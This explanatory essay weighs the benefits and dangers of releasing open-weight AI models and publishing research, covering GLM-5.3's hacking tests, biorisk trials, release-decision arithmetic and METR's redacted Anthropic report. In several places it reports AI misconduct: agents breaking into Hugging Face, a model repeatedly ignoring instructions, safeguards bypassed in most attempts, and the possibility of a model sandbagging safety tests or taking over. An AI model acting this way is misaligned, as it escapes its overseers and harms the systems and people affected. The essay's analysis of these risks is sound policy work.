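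Anthropic has the best grade in the index but also some of the fiercest critics. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also point to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web named Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. That ranking is compatible with the criticism, because the top grade was only a C+.

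Anthropic endorses the option of slowing or stopping frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. By the end of November it had also postponed pre-training of its next frontier model. Its insistence on a collective pause answers the charge of abandoning a promise better than the charge of racing, because a company that can't end a race alone can still choose not to lead it.

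Even a developer that keeps its weights closed may not know what its customers are doing. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, when journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

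"Leaders careful, followers careless" therefore describes fairly well who tests and discloses more, but it is a bad rule for judging a particular company. Someone relying on it would misjudge xAI, if they counted it among the leaders, and would miss the change at Z.ai. They would also have had no warning of what happened to Hugging Face.

### Accidents and attacks

A careless developer does damage by accident, when its system escapes a test or does something its operators never asked for, while a malicious user does damage on purpose, with a system that may be working as its developer intended. Better containment would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Closed weights didn't prevent it, since OpenAI's model was already closed, but they are more useful against malicious users.

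The same model can raise both worries. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the strongest performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, which would interest a criminal. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which should concern an honest company that wanted to run it on its own network.

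### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find weaknesses in software by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model trailed both at the harder job of writing *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

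Others have since confirmed that the model is capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference this small.

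Anthropic's researchers were most worried about GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accepted that defenders can use the model too. The US government's CAISI (2026) had found a similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

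Part of this difference probably comes from the kind of release rather than how hard Z.ai tried. Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still applies once someone downloads the weights, and users can undo much of it. With more care, Z.ai could have made misuse less convenient, but it couldn't have given downloaded weights the protection that a controlled service has.

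### Whether anyone has used it to do harm

Anthropic sells a rival product, and so do others who raised the alarm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned in August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He wrote this a few weeks after his own company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. At least one critic without an obvious stake, the programmer behind jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, said Anthropic was right in this case despite its financial motive. The programmer had already published a similar warning about GLM 5.3-flash, a cheaper version.

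The best reply came from Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and has long defended open models. As Blanco recounts, Lambert pointed out on 6 October that the weights had been available for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to them. He thought this weakened the argument for banning open models.

The lack of reported harm from GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that the model has done little harm. If it had made crime much easier, somebody would probably have noticed. However, attackers seldom say which model they used, and victims usually can't find out. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on a private computer. Evidence of harm from open weights would therefore be scarce even if the harm were common.

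Later that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) questioned his earlier view. Researchers had disclosed a rush of critical software flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the coding platform GitLab, and people had begun to call the month "Black October". Lambert described this as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He took some comfort from reports that security teams were overstretched, because it meant people were working hard on fixes.

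Black October is stronger evidence about AI in general than about open weights. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits with OpenAI's and Google's models, which are closed. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation. The theft that month of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance isn't evidence of harm from open weights either. The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, and the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that nothing else about the attack needed AI.

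### When the repair helps the attacker first

A study from the end of October shows more precisely how an open model could give attackers an advantage. Open-source projects often publish a security fix in their code some time before ordinary users receive the update, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. This has always been a risk, but turning a fix into a working exploit used to take time and rare skill.

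In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of Firefox. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 to make and needed only one click from the victim.

The effect depends on timing. Suppose a project publishes a fix two weeks before users get it. If attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, most users have the fix before the attack is ready. If a model builds the exploit in two days, users are exposed for twelve days. The project could close that window by shipping updates faster or keeping fixes private until release, without anyone having to restrict AI. But Firefox has professional staff and updates itself, while a hospital that runs old software or a company that installs updates once a quarter stays exposed for much longer.

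### What the leaders' models can do now

Closed models give some idea of what open ones may be able to do next. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. The network was well defended, and its designers had not planted any weaknesses for the models to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over the network. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk.

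The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a mistake in the setup gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. The testers also used the models with the safeguards switched off, an option ordinary OpenAI customers don't have.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. If that gap continued, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November, would arrive around May or June 2027, and one that matched GPT-6 Astra might come sooner. The estimate could easily be wrong because the jump in capability was large, but it gives hospitals and power companies a rough deadline. AISI's test was artificial because it used a model without safeguards. Once an open-weight model this capable is released, anyone with enough computing power will be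 able to run it without safeguards.

### Why a cyberattack is easier to repair than an epidemic

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe explain how to judge such cases in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They were responding to people in AI who borrowed conclusions from computer security, where experts had long argued that publishing a flaw makes everyone safer because it gets fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is often true of software but can't be assumed in other fields.

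How much a publication helps attackers depends on how much it adds to what they could have learned anyway, and whether they have the skill and resources to apply it. The same is true for defenders, who need to find a remedy, which may not exist, and then get it to everyone at risk. Publication can therefore help attackers more in one case and defenders more in another, even when the two discoveries look equally alarming.

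| | A flaw in widely used software | A method for making a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker still needs | A computer and a target | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| Whether a remedy exists | Nearly always, since programmers can rewrite the code | Sometimes, after long research |
| How it reaches people | An update, which costs almost nothing to copy | Factories, clinics and willing patients |
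| What happens if it comes late | Theft and disruption, mostly recoverable | Deaths |

A biological attack takes more work to prepare than a cyberattack, and far more work to respond to. In cybersecurity both sides can move fast, so much depends on who adopts the new tools sooner.

Joshua Saxe is fairly hopeful about defenders' prospects. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he points out that defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack. They also have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation they choose, while defenders have been losing for years and have good reason to try something new. He adds that models good enough to write convincing fraudulent messages have been available for some time without transforming crime. However, he expects governments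 to turn open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons by training them further. Saxe wrote this before GLM-5.3 came out, and he has since co-founded a security company.

Zhang is more pessimistic, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them. A hacker can also use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a bank can't let an unreliable tool rewrite its payment system. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

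The Hugging Face breach gives some support to both of them. *when guardrails go wrong* treats it as a clear example of open models making defence easier, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 analysed the intrusion after closed tools had refused to. The analysis was useful, but it came after the agents had got in. Saxe's question about who adopts the tools first seems the right one, and the answer is probably different for Google than for a small-town water company.

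### What a laboratory trial found

In biology the main question is whether a model can supply the practical skill that an attacker lacks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) starts from the fact that the same capabilities make AI useful both to honest biologists and to people who want to cause an outbreak. Results on written tests, including OpenAI's for gpt-oss, suggest that models know a great deal, but someone who knows the answer to a question about laboratory work may still be unable to do the work.

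Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from the AI models of mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group with only the internet, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

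The experiment is good and the result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence because the trial was so small. Those percentages amount to four or five people in each group. If AI had doubled the chance of success, from 7% to 14%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect roughly seven times in ten. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

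The trial also used models from mid-2025. Anyone can now download better ones, and nobody has repeated the trial with them on this scale. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist who is missing one piece of knowledge, or a group with a laboratory and several years, might get much more out of the same model. In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme would have good reason to avoid a service that an American company monitors, and open weights would give it a model it could run in private.

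## Weighing both effects before publishing or releasing

Releasing a model could let a hostile state run it in private, but it might also stop a company from gaining unchecked power. One way to compare these effects is to estimate the *expected value* of the release by multiplying how good or bad each result would be by its probability, then adding the products.

### A formula for the decision

The formula below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured most of its quantities, but it shows what someone has to believe to favour publishing.

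Net benefit = (Δ*P* × *L*) − Σ(*a* × *c* × *h*)

The first part is the levelling effect. *L* is the loss if a small group uses advanced AI to capture control, and Δ*P* is how much publication lowers the probability of that. The second part is the danger from the people who receive the work. For each recipient, *a* is the capability the work adds. Carelessness, *c*, is the chance that each unit of added capability leads to a disaster, by accident or on purpose, and *h* is the harm a disaster would do. Σ means adding up the results for all recipients.

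*L* and *h* have to be in the same units, so whoever uses the formula must decide how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with, say, a million deaths. People who agree on every probability may still disagree about this comparison.

Added capability counts only if the recipient would not soon have had it anyway. If a follower would have discovered a method in two months, publication gives it the method two months sooner, however important the method is. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay of July 2026, applies similar reasoning to holding models back. It argues that while open models trailed by at least six months, there was a good case for restricting a new model for two months so that defenders could repair their systems. The essay doubts that this case still held after Kimi K3, although later tests still put open models six to seven months behind at hacking.

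This discount is easy to abuse. Suppose three companies know the same dangerous method, and each publishes it because it expects another to do so within a month. Each can claim to have added almost nothing, even if all three would have withheld the method had they trusted each other.

The leader also reads a university's papers, and because it has far more compute, it may gain more from them than its followers do. If so, the gap grows, Δ*P* becomes negative, and publication makes capture more likely.

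### Two invented cases

Suppose a university team has discovered two training methods, one that works on a few rented chips and one that helps only in training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Some real improvements also seem to help only at that scale.

Suppose capture would do 10,000 units of harm, and measure capability in months of progress. Suppose also that each month by which followers narrow the gap lowers the probability of capture by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces expected harm by 10 units. Each month by which the gap widens increases expected harm by 10 units.

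| Recipient | Chance of disaster per added month | Harm from a disaster | Expected harm per added month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.05% | 4,000 | 2 |
| Followers | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 |
| Small groups | 0.2% | 500 | 1 |

In this example, the leader is the most careful, but its models are the most capable, so its accidents do the most harm. A few people in the small groups want to cause damage.

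| | Cheap method | Large-scale method |
|---|---|---|
| Leader gains | 1 month | 3 months |
| Followers gain | 3 months | 1 month |
| Small groups gain | 4 months | Nothing |
| Levelling effect | +20 | −20 |
| Expected harm | 12 | 8 |
| Net benefit | +8 | −28 |

Based on these numbers, the team should publish the cheap method and withhold the large-scale one. Publishing the large-scale method would do harm even if every follower were perfectly careful, because it mainly helps the leader get further ahead.

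The answer for the large-scale method changes if the leader discovered it. Followers then gain a month from publication and the leader gains nothing, so the levelling effect is +10. Subtracting the expected harm of 2 leaves a net benefit of +8. Unfortunately, a leader has a strong commercial reason to keep such a method secret, while academics build their careers on publishing.

The net benefit of publishing the cheap method depends heavily on what followers would have found anyway. If they were about to discover most of it, so that publication gave them one month instead of three, the gap wouldn't change. The expected harm would still be 8, half of it from small groups that would never have found the method themselves, so the net benefit would be −8.

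Other assumptions can reverse the answer. If small groups could use the method to design a virus, and a disaster they caused did more than 1,500 units of harm instead of 500, the team should not publish. It also should not publish if narrowing the gap by a month lowers the probability of capture by less than 0.06 percentage points. That reduction is probably the hardest figure to estimate, since no one has ever captured control this way.

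The formula also omits Bostrom's concern that close rivals make the leader itself less careful. If publishing the cheap method raised the leader's overall chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, that would subtract another 8 units and cancel the benefit.

Some followers might themselves use AI to seize power or wage war. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an older discussion thread that generally favours openness, treats terrorism as a less central danger than a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions of people. Someone who shares that fear should give such a state its own row in the table, with a much larger figure for harm.

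The team could share the cheap method with followers instead of publishing it to everyone or telling nobody. If its conditions for sharing kept the method from small groups, the expected harm would fall from 12 to 8 and the net benefit would rise to +12.

### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar comparison using his own estimates, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025). He considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, and Greenblatt thought other companies had one or soon would.

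He estimated that releasing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. That average could reflect no deaths in most years and tens of millions in a rare one. He put the death toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million and thought open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

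Multiplying 30 million deaths by 0.1% gives only 30,000 a year. To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by 0.33 percentage points, well above "somewhat more than 0.1%", or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt mentions that a few extreme outbreaks account for much of the expected harm. If the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people rose by about 1 in 14,000, that would add the missing 70,000 deaths. So his total is possible, but if the chance of a Covid-like pandemic rises by only about 0.1 points, most of those deaths come from outbreaks far worse than Covid, and he doesn't say how likely those are.

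Vasco Grilo, who commented on the post, asked whether anyone had modelled these deaths. He calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At that rate, there would be 2.36 million deaths in 2025, so Greenblatt's figure implies a rise of about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether this was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on surveys of experts, but believed they weren't public yet.

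He weighed these deaths against a reduction in the risk that AI systems would take over from humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model freely and study its internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought greater awareness would also reduce the risk of people using AI to stage a coup. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average.

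Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people. A year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced that expected number of deaths by more than one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, the reduction would have to exceed 1%. Greenblatt's conclusion depends heavily on his high estimate of the danger from AI takeover. It also depends on open weights lowering that danger at all, and nobody could measure a change of one part in 16,000 or even tell whether it was a fall or a rise. He recognises that outsiders might use open weights to make AI more capable, which he thinks would probably be bad.

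Some commenters thought he had overestimated the benefit to safety research. They pointed out that outside researchers had barely used the largest open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and mostly worked with versions small enough to run cheaply. If so, releasing only small models would preserve most of the benefit with less risk, since small models become dangerous later than large ones. Others expected researchers to move to larger models as the tools improved. Another commenter worried that a model might hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly in its developer's safety tests, and that the developer would then release it for anyone to run.

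Greenblatt did not recommend releasing such models. He described release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought a company would be acting aggressively if it released them without approval from an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. But he also thought people who mainly fear AI takeover should not campaign against release. He would see much less benefit in open weights if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

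He also suggested ways to reduce the risk from release. A developer could remove virology from the training data. He guessed this might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, bringing his estimate down to between 33,000 and 50,000 deaths a year, even though terrorists could retrain the model on that material. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders and buyers could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, whether or not the model was open.

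### When Greenblatt would stop open release

Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can do any of the following:

- significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- copy themselves, adapt and keep running without human help
- significantly speed up research into biological weapons, beyond helping amateurs.

Closed models may already have passed the first of these thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the September 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. If open models continue to trail by three to ten months, one as capable as Opus 5.5 should arrive by July 2027.

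But the speed-up depends on a company and its computers as much as on the model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the compute ordinary users have. A person who downloads a model like Opus 5.5 won't get Anthropic's speed-up. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that developers behind the frontier couldn't use open models to start a cycle of self-improvement, because training and research need so much compute. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, but the argument fits what other researchers have found about compute. Greenblatt's threshold would be more useful if it specified how much a release speeds up the people who receive it.

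Greenblatt makes an exception for releases that leak important new algorithms: he thinks it is bad to release a model that reveals a substantial advance the most relevant competitors don't know about. Releasing the weights also reveals the network's design, and an expert may be able to infer something about the training data from the model's outputs. Greenblatt gives this concern only limited importance because most AI companies leak their secrets anyway.

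It is unclear how often a release reveals anything new. *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, an older forum comment, doubts that releases by Meta and others brought human-level AI any closer, and says this is because the commenter knew of no especially interesting method given away with the weights. More recent releases may reveal more. According to Latent Space (2026), Moonshot published full details of Kimi K3's design along with its weights in July. The leading developers may not have learned anything useful from this, but they have the compute to test whatever was new to them.

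### Scott Alexander's proposal to wait

Scott Alexander gives similar advice for a different reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he predicts that open-weight AI probably won't last, but he would rather wait for a first small disaster than spend political effort banning it now. He thinks the public hates preparing for threats but loves reacting to them, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In his view, campaigners should therefore demand early action only where the first warning would come too late.

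Alexander thinks AI takeover is such a case, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doesn't think hacking is one, because criminals would use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He admits that accepting such losses sounds callous, but he expects a campaign for an early ban to fail and to use up goodwill that safety advocates need for other causes.

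Biological weapons are harder to fit into this argument. Alexander is reassured that most bioterrorists are incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state attackers, the median number of deaths is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects even two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack to make governments act.

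The strongest objection, as Alexander recognises, is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that a small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning. Suppose somebody attempts an attack once every two years on average. Going from making attacks twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the process takes three years, and the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 78%. If each takes one month, the chance is only 31%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would improve the odds of an early warning.

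More seriously, governments can't withdraw open weights. After the first disaster a government could forbid new releases, but the model the attackers used would still be on thousands of private computers, along with every better one released before the ban. Waiting until then to restrict releases is safe only if the world can tolerate those models permanently.

Greenblatt's estimate also conflicts with Alexander's optimism. Most of the expected deaths in the estimate come from a small chance of an enormous pandemic, and the first such attack might be the enormous one. Alexander's approach is reasonable for hacking, where small attacks happen every day and people can repair most of the damage, but it is much riskier for biology.

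### What Anthropic withheld from METR's readers

When a leading developer withholds information, its rivals and everyone who might hold it to account learn less. The clearest example is METR's November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the report to avoid helping competitors.

METR included a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe. According to Bot Mutiny, this material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften such criticism.

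*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Some of the redacted material would probably help competitors. For instance, a rival that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome could copy its priorities without repeating its mistakes.

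Other information would have been important for the public to know and almost no help to a rival. In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The company's two statements are compatible, but only readers of the private version knew how close to two the estimate was.

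*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this in November, almost four months later.

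Outside scrutiny can find real faults when evaluators are free to explain them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Readers could judge that criticism for themselves. METR could also say that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That assessment concerned AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, so it may have involved fewer trade secrets than a study of how fast a company improves its models.

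Politicians have started to ask for the missing evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who heads its operations in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off" that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

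Byrne's request is a good test of Anthropic's stated reason. If the company mainly fears helping rivals, it should be much more willing to show the report to a committee that promises confidentiality than to publish it. Members could leak it, but there would be few of them, and they don't train models. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions if there would have been no report without them, and suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full version. Either disclosure would let someone outside Anthropic judge whether the secrecy did more good than harm.

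### Safety findings, capability methods and weights

Developers should usually publish safety findings. A better way to detect hidden loyalties, for example, makes recipients less careless and adds little to what their models can do. It also matters much less if the leader benefits from such a finding, because using it makes the leader safer, not just stronger. The same applies to evidence about how fast AI is improving, as long as the authors can report the pace without revealing the methods behind it.

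Some safety findings add capability. A technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, so its discoverers need to treat it partly as a capability method. Other findings, such as a way around a model's safeguards, are useful to attackers. If the model runs as a service, the researcher can tell the developer first and publish after the fix. If the weights are open, waiting achieves less because the developer can't fix copies that other people hold.

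For capability methods, the main question is who will gain most. A university should be most hesitant to publish a method that seems to work better with more compute, since frontier developers have the most. A small experiment might not reveal this effect. The university could ask a public computing centre to test the method at a larger scale first, though this would take money and time that many academics don't have. If the method helps groups with small budgets most, publishing it probably narrows the gap between them and frontier developers, and the remaining concern is what small groups could do with it.

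Releasing weights gives a finished capability to people who could never have built it. Weights are therefore more useful than a paper to a hospital or a dissident, but also to a terrorist. They help a competitor build the next model less than a paper does. So the developer has to think mainly about the most dangerous users and what they can already download.

A developer can also delay releasing weights, which may be better than releasing them now because a release can't be undone. Waiting is worthwhile only if tests in the meantime can distinguish a beneficial release from a harmful one. Suppose the developer thinks a release is equally likely to have a net benefit of 10 units or a net harm of 20. Releasing now has an expected value of −5. If three months of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay would reduce the value by 1 unit, the developer can test first and release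 only if the tests show a net benefit, for an expected value of +4.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a policy of this kind. The company, which released two open-weight models in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small, asks both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It stages releases to give defenders time and repeatedly chooses the most open option the evidence supports. If the world isn't ready for a model today, it could become ready later without any change to the model, for instance once DNA suppliers screen their orders properly.
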